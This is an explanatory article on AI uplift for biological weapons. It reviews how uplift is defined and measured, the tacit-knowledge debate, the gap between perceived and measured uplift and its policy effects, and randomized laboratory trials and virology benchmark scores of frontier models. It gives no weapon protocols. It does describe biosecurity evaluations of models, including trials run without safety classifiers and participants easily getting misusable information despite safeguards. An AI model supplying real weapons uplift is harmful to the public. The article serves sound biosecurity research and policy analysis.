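# Perceived and measured AI uplift for biological weapons, and its effects on policy

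## What AI uplift is, and how belief about it differs from measurement

AI uplift for biological weapons is the extra ability an AI system gives someone trying to make or use such a weapon, compared with what that person could do without it. Since 2023, researchers have run controlled trials to test for it, AI companies have added safeguards to models they could not show were safe, and governments have written biological risk into their AI policies.

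Measured uplift comes from comparing people who have AI with similar people who don't. Perceived uplift is how much an official, a company, an expert or a would-be attacker believes AI helps, whatever the trials have found. People act on perceived uplift, which can be higher or lower than measured uplift. It is often hard to tell which, partly because "uplift" can refer to several different comparisons.

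### A comparison with four parts

A claim that a model gives uplift is incomplete unless it specifies the user, the task, the AI system and what the user would otherwise have relied on (the baseline). Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, define uplift as what a non-expert gains "relative to public tools alone", and they want each study to set its scoring and decision rule in advance. For biology, they define a non-expert as someone who has completed at least one college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a similar subject but has not finished a biology degree. A result for that group is weak evidence about people who have never taken such a course, or about biology graduates.

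The baseline is the easiest part to leave out. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) criticize an influential 2023 classroom exercise for this omission. Small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might plan an attack, but no comparison group did the same assignment with only the internet. The exercise could therefore show that chatbots supply relevant information, but not that they add anything beyond what a search engine provides.

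An invented example shows how much the result depends on these choices. Researchers give people either two months to complete a harmless laboratory exercise or a day to write a plan for it. The new AI model is the same in every row. The risk ratio is the success rate with that model divided by the success rate at baseline.

| User | Task | Baseline | Success at baseline | Success with new model | Risk ratio |
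|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Laboratory exercise | Textbooks only | 2% | 15% | 7.5 |
| Novices | Laboratory exercise | Internet | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Novices | Laboratory exercise | Last year's AI model | 14% | 15% | 1.07 |
| Trained biologists | Laboratory exercise | Internet | 60% | 72% | 1.2 |
| Novices | Written plan | Internet | 20% | 60% | 3 |

Here, the claims "AI makes novices more than seven times as likely to succeed" and "the new model makes almost no difference" are both true of the same novices and the same model. Which group gains more also depends on whether the gain is expressed as a ratio or in percentage points. Compared with the internet, novices have the larger ratio in the laboratory (1.5 versus 1.2), but biologists have the larger percentage-point gain (12 versus 5). Which gain is more worrying depends on how many novices and biologists would ever try, which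 a trial can't measure.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A company releasing a model might reasonably compare it with what is already on the market. A government that wants to know whether AI has changed the threat needs a baseline without AI. Using only the first kind of comparison can miss how small increases accumulate. If each of ten successive releases has a ratio of just 1.1 over the one before, the combined ratio is about 2.6.

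*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents conflicting uses of the word "uplift" among organisations. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has used the term for any increase in human performance from AI access. The British government's AI safety institute has reserved it for help with real-world harm. OpenAI has used it for the change in performance between one model version and the next, with no human in the comparison. The paper also recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of people, task and system.

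Studies differ most in the tasks they set. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) separates knowledge-based uplift, which shows up in written plans and protocols, from what it calls "real" uplift, which shows up when people do the laboratory work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, points out that even in the laboratory, giving participants a clear protocol tests something different from giving them a goal and few instructions.

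### Who gains, and what stands in their way

Novices have the most room to improve but are the least able to use the help they get. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. A state programme already employs specialists, so its proportional gain is probably small, but a small improvement on top of trained staff, proprietary data and good facilities could matter more in absolute terms than a large improvement to someone starting from nearly nothing. Organised groups fall between lone individuals and state programmes, because they can pool skills and act on information in ways an individual can't. *International AI Safety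 Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, describes an open debate over whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or mainly brings in new people.

All of these actors face several barriers. They need information about what to do, and the practical skill to do it and to notice when it has gone wrong. They need materials, including equipment and supplies, some of which governments and sellers control. They also need the organisation to keep people with different skills working together through a series of stages, usually in secret. A chatbot helps most directly with information. It may also help with planning and troubleshooting, but it doesn't supply a laboratory, and Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials.

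A large gain at one barrier can still leave the overall chance of success small. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that AI raises the chance of getting past the information barrier from 30% to 90%, and that the chance of getting past everything else is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance then triples, from 3 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. Even that tripling assumes that people who get past the first barrier only because of AI are as good at the rest as those who got past it unaided. That seems doubtful, because someone who needed a chatbot to understand the literature is probably also worse in the laboratory, unless the chatbot helps there too.

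### Tacit knowledge

Whether AI can supply tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't fully put into words, is part of a dispute much older than chatbots. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) draws on the work of Harry Collins to separate three kinds. Weak tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been. Somatic tacit knowledge is the physical feel for a procedure that comes from repeating it. Collective tacit knowledge exists only among specialists who work together. A chatbot can plausibly supply much of the weak kind when asked, but the other two look much harder to get from text.

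The strongest historical case for the barrier comes from the Soviet Union. A plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, received detailed protocols and samples for a weapon that another institute had designed. Production still took five years and required the original scientists to work on site. Ouagrham-Gormley uses this case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* to argue that AI-generated instructions are only more written information. Users must still adapt them to local equipment and conditions, and a non-expert can't recognise the mistakes in them. Ouagrham-Gormley had already argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) that secrecy makes these problems worse, because people in a covert programme can't share knowledge freely.

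On the other side, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) argues that language models may be materially lowering this barrier, since novices with AI often reached expert level on computer-based tasks. Chan and colleagues describe a further analysis that calls the tacit-knowledge barrier overstated, and review systems in which AI directs laboratory robots, which could eventually replace some skilled manual work. Ouagrham-Gormley would presumably reply that, as she writes, each new biological technology since the 1980s has brought predictions that expertise was about to stop mattering. That record should lower confidence in the latest prediction, but it doesn't refute it, because language models can answer questions about what has just gone wrong and manuals for earlier technologies could not.

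The two sides' best evidence hardly overlaps. The Soviet cases concern state production at a scale that a small group might never need, while the computer-based tasks involve no physical laboratory work. Trials in which novices do that work are more relevant. The largest so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), found at most modest gains and cautions that its results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case. The evidence therefore supports a weaker conclusion than either side usually draws, that tacit knowledge is a real barrier whose size is uncertain and possibly shrinking.

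### Chatbots and design tools

"AI" in this debate means both chatbots and biological design tools. Chatbots run on large language models, which learn mostly from text and answer in ordinary language. Biological design tools learn from data such as protein and DNA sequences, and predict structures or propose new molecules. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* illustrates the difference in ease of use. Its writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure-prediction tool, and got lost in the results.

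The main worry about chatbots is that more people become able to act, while the main worry about design tools is that already capable people could go further, perhaps towards something that doesn't exist in nature. Designs often fail when tested, so design tools, like chatbots, don't remove the need for laboratory work. We learn almost nothing about the worry over design tools from a trial of novices with chatbots. Testing it would take experts, who are scarce, working near the limit of what anyone can do, and much of that work would be too dangerous to perform or publish.

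The two kinds of tool also differ in access. Companies can monitor a chatbot that runs on their own servers, but a review that Chan and colleagues cite found that 61.5% of the design tools it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. The boundary between the two kinds is becoming less clear, because AI agents can now operate specialised tools for a user and explain the output in plain language. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much more accessible this makes the tools, or on whether novices or experts benefit more.

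### Whose belief matters, and how it goes wrong

Officials' beliefs matter because officials write rules and budgets. Company leaders decide which safeguards a model gets, and they also influence officials. Peppin and colleagues describe a flurry of media reports, often featuring chief executives, that developed into government attention. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expressed a belief about people's motives as well as about models when he wrote that if many malicious people get an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

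A government that thinks AI has made biological weapons easier for a rival state to develop may expand its own biological work, and the rival may then draw the same conclusion about that government. Perceived uplift can also influence potential attackers. RAND (2026), announcing its report *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, lists motivation alongside technical and operational barriers that AI is lowering. If someone attempts an attack only because he has heard that a chatbot makes it easy, perceived uplift has increased the number of attempts even if measured uplift is zero.

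Several things pull belief away from measurement, and they don't all pull the same way.

By the time researchers have recruited participants, run a trial and published it, companies have released better models. RAND's early comparison of attack plans, for example, covered models as of summer 2023. Readers who treat published results as current may therefore underestimate uplift. People also misread null results. A small trial that finds no statistically significant difference often can't rule out a sizeable one, but someone summarizing it can easily turn "no significant uplift" into "no uplift".

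The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that key evidence about malicious actors, their technical bottlenecks and AI safety assessments is kept confidential to prevent misuse. Legal limits, including the treaty ban on biological weapons, also push researchers towards harmless stand-in tasks. When an official sounds more alarmed than the public record warrants, outsiders can't tell whether the official has seen secret evidence, which makes it hard to judge whether policy has gone further than the evidence supports.

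Security planners also reason from the worst case, because their job is to ask what a capable enemy could do. Their answers become misleading when someone repeats them as estimates of what is likely. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks starting from worst-case scenarios hides the difficulties real users have with AI-generated instructions.

Publicity can also shape belief about uplift. Jefferson and colleagues recount how Drew Endy, a founder of synthetic biology, told potential backers that the field would make biology easy to engineer, and also pointed to the danger of losing control of it. The promise and the threat rested on the same claim. AI companies are in a similar position today. A statement can also be defensible and still suggest too much. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) asserts that language models can now give "meaningful technical guidance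 across the pathogen engineering process". A hurried reader will take this claim about information as a claim about weapons.

Commercial interest can also push the other way. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares some demands for more proof before regulation with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. It also says that harms that are hard to study get less research.

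### Acting before proof

Not every gap between belief and measurement is an error. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year, and the outbreak it might prevent would cost $1 trillion. On expected cost alone, the safeguard pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that outbreak by more than 1 in 10,000. No trial with a few hundred participants can show whether it does. Requiring trial evidence first therefore means, in effect, choosing to go without the safeguard, whatever the true probability is.

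The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" covers cases where nobody can assign probabilities, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies it to justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence. RAND argues for acting early on more practical grounds. Some safeguards take years to build, so a government that waits until the danger is undeniable won't have them ready in time.

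One objection to this reasoning is that it would justify almost any measure against any imagined catastrophe that is large enough. The measures also have downsides. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, and Ouagrham-Gormley points to costly and ineffective biosecurity projects that followed the attacks of September 2001. The argument in the invented case above depends on the factual claim that the safeguard lowers the risk, and that claim needs evidence.

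Much therefore depends on which early action people want. Restricting a widely used research tool is burdensome and hard to undo. Requiring companies to test their models and disclose the results is less burdensome, and it produces some of the missing evidence. Stephen Casper and colleagues want regulators to begin with measures like these. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which Casper co-wrote, concluded in 2024 that the available science did not support the popular fears about AI and biological weapons. The two positions are consistent, because the paper assessed what studies had shown by then and the proposal is about what to do while the studies are poor.

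## Controlled trials of people doing biology with and without AI

The first controlled studies of AI uplift tested planning on paper. In January 2024, RAND published a comparison of attack plans written by teams with either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot, using models from the previous summer. The judges' scores showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The same month, OpenAI published *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation*, a study of 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 students. All of them had the internet, and some in each group also had GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored slightly higher on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

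Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the models they tested are long out of date and a good written plan is weak evidence that its writer could carry it out.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In summer 2025 Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. It published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most participants were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

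The participants, all novices, first had four hours of training in how to use chatbots. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests.

The five tasks were accurate pipetting, growing cells, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together they model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers chose harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody could combine the products into something dangerous. Participants received a goal for each task and access to a stocked laboratory, but no protocol and no lessons on the equipment. They had to pick what they needed from an inventory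 that included irrelevant items. They had 39 four-hour sessions and could attempt each task as often as they liked, but could not study the subject at home.

The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began, and the staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provided part of the funding, and employees of several AI companies helped design the trial. A finding of little uplift suits those companies, but advance registration and blind scoring left few ways for that interest to change the result.

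The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible both with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters and with AI more than doubling it. With so few successes, two more in the AI group would have raised the ratio to about 1.2.

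The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest lead was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. However, the researchers tested only whether the AI group did better, which makes the P values roughly half what an ordinary two-sided test would give. They also made no correction for testing several tasks, so one result this strong would not be very surprising even if AI had no effect.

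They also fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks, which uses the results of each task to inform the estimates for the others and allows for differences in skill between participants. For a "typical" task of this kind, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that, if the model is right, contains the true value with 95% probability) from 0.74 to 2.62. The raw result has the same upper limit, but this is a coincidence, as the two were calculated separately. For the three core tasks together, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

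The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than a planned one. Much of the information behind the pooled figure probably comes from cell culture, where successes were common. Still, the pooled figure is a better summary than the raw 0.79 because it uses everyone's results, not only those of the nine people who completed the sequence.

People with AI also got further before they stopped. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. For each task, the statistical model estimated a probability between 81% and 96% that AI helped people progress. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend. Being ahead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps within a task aren't independent.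 If more people in one group start a task, that group will probably stay ahead for several steps, whether or not AI helps with those steps.

It is hard to say whether the AI group's extra progress would have led to more completed tasks with more time. The AI group fell behind the internet group only at the last step of cloning. In that task, people with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the right materials about as often as the internet group, so some of their early requests seem to have been mistaken.

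### How large an effect the trial could have found

The trial could not have established that AI made no difference, because its statistical power was low. Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

Suppose AI truly doubles the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. By the usual standard, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting this, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

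n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 is the value for the 5% level and 0.84 the value for 80% power. With these rates, n ≈ 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) ÷ 0.066², or about 317. Active Site had 76 and 77.

The table applies the same approximation to other effects. The last column shows the cost if it rises in proportion to the number of people. The starting point is the trial's cost, which METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, puts at $1.9 million.

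| True risk ratio | People needed per group | Chance that groups of 76 and 77 detect it | Rough cost of a large enough trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1,640 | 9% | $41 million |
| 2 | 317 | 28% | $8 million |
| 3 | 99 | 69% | $2.5 million |
| 4 | 51 | 93% | $1.3 million |

If AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have had about a 30% chance of detecting the effect. Active Site calculated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its figure is higher because it used a one-sided test, which requires weaker evidence to reach significance. By either calculation, a non-significant result was likely whether AI had no effect or doubled a novice's chances, so the result is only weak evidence about which is true.

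A trial of this size would very probably have detected a fourfold gain, and the upper bound of both intervals is 2.62. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory in eight weeks. It provides little evidence about whether the models helped somewhat, since only a very large trial could confirm an effect as small as the pooled estimate of 1.4.

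The study was underpowered because the researchers had expected a wider gap between the groups. From pilot simulations, they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic about both groups. Cloning and virus production were much harder for novices than expected, while cell culture was much easier, although it had seemed a good example of a skill that people need a mentor to learn.

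### What the participants believed

The trial also recorded what participants in both groups thought of AI. Between the second week and the eighth, people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people in the AI group became less convinced that it was helping.

Both groups gave similar scores for effort, frustration and performance on a standard workload questionnaire, so general frustration doesn't seem to explain the split. The researchers conclude that the AI users had run into limits specific to the models. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. That makes sense because some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading a description.

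Neither group could easily judge how much AI helps. Participants in the internet group could blame their failures on not having a chatbot, without finding out what it would have told them. Those in the AI group saw the chatbot's wrong answers but didn't know how far they would have got without it. AI may still have helped them even though their opinion of it fell, and judging by the step-by-step results, it probably did help a little.

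The internet group may be the more relevant one for perceived uplift in general, because most people who worry about AI and biological weapons, and perhaps most who might be tempted to build one, have never tried to learn laboratory work with a chatbot. If they resemble the internet group, they will tend to expect more from AI than its users report. This is a guess from one trial of mostly students, but the trial is one of the few cases in which researchers measured uplift and belief about uplift in the same people.

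People with AI access sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% uploaded images for the models to analyse. Heavier users were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for this comparison. The advice may not have been much use. However, participants chose how much to use the AI, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which could hide a benefit.

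### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in the same month, seems to show a very different result. The study, led by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores.

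In one part of the study, ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through the six sets of written questions over two months. They alternated between using AI and going without, so each person's results with AI could be compared with their own results without it. In the other part, another 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds and some programming experience did the two sets of long coding problems, usually one problem each, either with or without AI. They had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

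The published ratio of 4.16 depends a lot on how badly people did without AI. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* gives accuracies of about 5% without AI and 17% with it. Those figures give a ratio of 3.4, so they can't be exactly the ones behind the published ratio, but they show that novices with AI still got most answers wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports similarly low scores on one of the question sets, a virology troubleshooting test, where novices with AI scored 28% and leading experts averaged 22%.

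The novices' advantage over the experts is less impressive given the test conditions. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues, while the novices had what the study calls ample time, which may explain part of their advantage. Also, only ten people answered the written questions. Their average looks precise because they answered many questions, but some participants had previous experience of testing language models or writing prompts for them, and a different ten might have gained noticeably less.

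Other features of the study would have made the gain look smaller. On one of the coding sets, everybody received the published paper that contained the key method, so the internet group did not have to find it. The participants also used models with safeguards, whereas Active Site's models had no safety classifiers. Even so, 89.6% reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused. There was clearly a substantial gain on this kind of task, though the exact multiplier is doubtful.

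### A pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (December 2025) describes a much smaller trial. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience in biology tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein, a routine three-day exercise. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

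If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about one time in four. A second attempt brought the AI group to four successes. The paper gives the internet group a final total of three, which would narrow the gap to one person, but the individual results it describes add up to two, which would leave the gap at two people. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so some people in the internet group may have succeeded only because of that help. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) describes a collaboration with OpenAI, the maker of the model, so the lab was not fully independent.

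The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. An earlier version of the set-up used a ChatGPT model that could take in video and sound, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. That problem went away with o1, but users complained that reading its long answers slowed the work.

From this experience the researchers concluded that studies of laboratory uplift should give up on statistical significance, because people vary too much and samples will always be too small, and should instead describe in detail where people get stuck and why. Active Site would probably disagree. The researchers have a point about small samples, but a government deciding how much to spend on a safeguard needs some idea of how large the effect is, which description can't provide.

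The two laboratories also had opposite problems with difficulty. Los Alamos found its exercise too easy, since people could mostly do it without AI, and recommends tasks that hardly anyone in the comparison group can finish. Active Site's core tasks were that hard, but hardly anyone with AI finished them either, so the trial lost most of its statistical power. A hard task is useful only if AI makes it much easier, and researchers don't know beforehand whether it will.

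### Why the results differ

| Study | People | Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* | 153 | Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Same trial | 153 | Cell culture only | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 10 | Three-day laboratory exercise, first attempt | 60% | 20% |
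| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 | Computer-based problems | 4.16 times as accurate | – |

Both large studies gave people OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so different models can't explain the studies' contrasting results.

The difference between the tasks explains much more. When the task is to answer a question, a participant can submit the model's answer. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so many participants would have scored higher by copying the model's answers. In a laboratory, someone who has the answer still has to do the work, see when it has failed and find out why.

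Computer-based tests also supply the questions, which experts have written using the right terms and including the relevant facts. Active Site's participants had a goal and a room full of equipment, and had to work out for themselves what to ask. A model that can answer an expert's question may be much less useful to someone who doesn't know which question to ask.

Errors also compound over a long procedure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives correct advice 85% of the time. It will do well on a test of separate questions, but a novice who follows its advice through a procedure that needs ten correct decisions will get all ten right only about 20% of the time. Active Site allowed unlimited attempts, which reduces this problem, but a second attempt helps only if the novice can tell which decision was wrong.

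Different baseline success rates explain part of the contrast. People without AI got very few of the computer-based answers right, which left room for a large ratio. In cell culture, 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, so the ratio could not have exceeded about 1.8 even if everyone with AI had succeeded.

The two studies don't contradict each other. The laboratory result should count for more in judging whether AI helps someone make a weapon, since nobody can make one without laboratory work. Better models could change that result a lot if bad advice held the AI group back, but may not change it much if the group lacked manual skill.

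### Wrong advice in the transcripts

In autumn 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reported what SecureBio and RAND found when they went back to the Active Site participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

They began with a part of the cloning task that requires no manual skill. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method for joining them. A language model should be able to solve this sequence puzzle when it has the necessary information.

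Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, but their notebooks showed that only 29 were working from a plan that could have succeeded. In their last attempt, 27 used a wrong combination of DNA pieces, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials, but many of those had requested several pieces of DNA, with the right ones somewhere among them. Twelve people succeeded. If all 12 were among the 29 with a workable plan, the success rate at the bench was about 41%, roughly twice the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

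Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes, as well as the lack of hands-on skill, may have kept uplift low. The transcripts support this, since the models often gave wrong advice about this puzzle. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, similarly told Hindustan Times that the models would quickly produce answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

Better advice might have roughly doubled the number of people who completed the cloning task. If all 60 people who requested materials had worked from a sound plan, and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a sound plan despite poor advice were presumably more able than those who didn't, and some of the others would have failed at the bench anyway. It also covers only one of the three tasks in the core sequence.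 Even so, a single correctable weakness in the models might have hidden an effect that policymakers would care about.

The recount covers only people with AI, so it doesn't show how many in the internet group also chose the wrong DNA. The models misled people if that group did better, but only failed to help, without doing harm, if it did as badly. Either way, the mistakes reflect the models of mid-2025 and aren't evidence of a permanent limit.

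The transcripts also illustrate Ouagrham-Gormley's point that non-experts can miss mistakes, since participants carried out plans that an experienced biologist would have rejected. But her argument is much weaker for a model that rarely gives bad advice, because a novice would then have few errors to miss.

### Trials with newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts and cope better with badly written prompts, so they expect that new trials could find more uplift. Torres has also noticed that newer models seem less prone to inventing plausible but wrong sequences. Correct advice on these questions doesn't mean that a novice would finish the work, though, since more than half of the 29 people with a sound plan still failed.

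No laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have reported results yet. In autumn 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials of more advanced models as yet to come, and Active Site had scheduled a follow-up for later in the year. Until such results appear, all public claims about how much current models help novices in a laboratory, including claims that they help little, are extrapolations.

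The wait is due more to a shortage of time and people than of money. The trial took a team of four more than a year of full attention, and four new frontier models with better biological abilities came out in the six months it took to publish the results. METR points out that the $1.9 million cost is comparable to that of leading biology benchmarks, one of which it puts at $2.9 million, and suggests that AI companies could pool funds for trials or that government AI safety institutes could run them.

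A quicker trial with the same design as the last one would still leave large gaps in the evidence. There is no good public data on whether AI most helps people with laboratory experience or people who are very skilled at using AI, a distinction Torres raises. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suspects that people with advanced biology degrees would gain more than novices. All the laboratory participants described here were novices working alone, and Active Site gave them a finished laboratory and supplies.

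The follow-up also needs more statistical power. With the same tasks, number of people and low success rate, it would again miss most true doublings of that rate. More participants would help, and so would naming progress through the steps as the main outcome in advance, because that measure uses information from everyone who started, not just the few who finished.

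## Tests of AI models on their own

No one has yet reported a laboratory trial of the 2026 models, so most public evidence about their biological abilities comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a model completes without a human user. One of the most widely used is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released in spring 2025.

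### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

The VCT has 322 questions, many with images, about practical problems in virology experiments. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*, virologists with doctorates wrote and checked the questions, and designed them to be hard to answer with a web search. The test leaves out openly hazardous material, and much of what it covers would be as useful to a vaccine researcher as to an attacker.

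In the standard format, each question comes with between four and ten statements. The person or model must select every true statement and no false ones, and gets no partial credit. If Sᵢ is the set of true statements for question i, Ŝᵢ is the set that the model selects and N is the number of questions, then

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 if they don't.

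This rule makes scores look low. If every question had six statements, and someone had an independent probability p of judging each one correctly, their score would be p⁶. Someone who judged 78% of statements correctly would score about 22%, someone who judged 90% correctly would score 53%, and someone who guessed would score under 2%. Real questions vary in length and their statements aren't independent, so the conversion is rough. But it suggests that a model with more than double an expert's score may be making about half as many mistakes, a smaller difference than the scores suggest.

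### "Better than 94% of experts"

To get a human baseline, SecureBio had about three dozen virologists answer questions in their own specialities. They worked alone under a time limit and could use the internet but not AI. They averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3, the best model when the test came out, scored 43.8%.

The more famous result is that o3 outperformed 94% of the experts, meaning that 94% of them scored lower than o3 did on the same questions. There were about three dozen experts, so o3 outperformed all but about two. The figure doesn't mean that o3 got 94% of the questions right, or that it would beat 94% of the world's virologists.

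The time limit and the ban on consulting colleagues probably lowered the experts' scores, since a virologist with a real problem can spend days on it and ask colleagues for help. An individual expert's score can also be based on very few questions. In a later comparison on another SecureBio benchmark, the model beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

### Scores since then

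In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model scored 52.0% on the full VCT, the highest score SecureBio said it had seen, and beat every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to beat every expert. Hindustan Times reports scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models, which is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's statement unless those scores come from newer models, part of the test or a different answer format.

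A revised VCT, dated July 2026, has 279 questions. The AI company Reflection ran 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the 107 questions that don't need images. GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4%, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). GPT-5.5 answered a different set of questions, so this result doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is better. But people can now use their own hardware to run a model that scored more than twice as high as the experts, and no company can monitor what they ask it.

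SecureBio has also built three related tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory methods, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work with pathogens of particular concern. World Class Biology requires written answers that only a few specialists could be expected to know.

| Benchmark | Expert reference | GPT-5.5, pre-release (SecureBio) | Best open-weight model (Reflection) |
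|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, all 322 questions | 22.1% | 52.0% | – |
| Revised VCT, 107 text-only questions | 21.1% | – | 56.4% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 64.7% | 61% |
| World Class Biology | 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% |

According to SecureBio, the typical expert scores below the reference figures in the last three rows. The two organisations may also have used different versions of the tests in those rows, so small differences between the model columns mean little.

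### What a high score means in a laboratory

For o3, these scores can be compared with laboratory results. In spring 2025, it beat nearly all the experts on the VCT. But in Active Site's trial that summer, o3 and the other models did not raise novices' success rate on the core tasks, apparently in part because the models' advice was often wrong.

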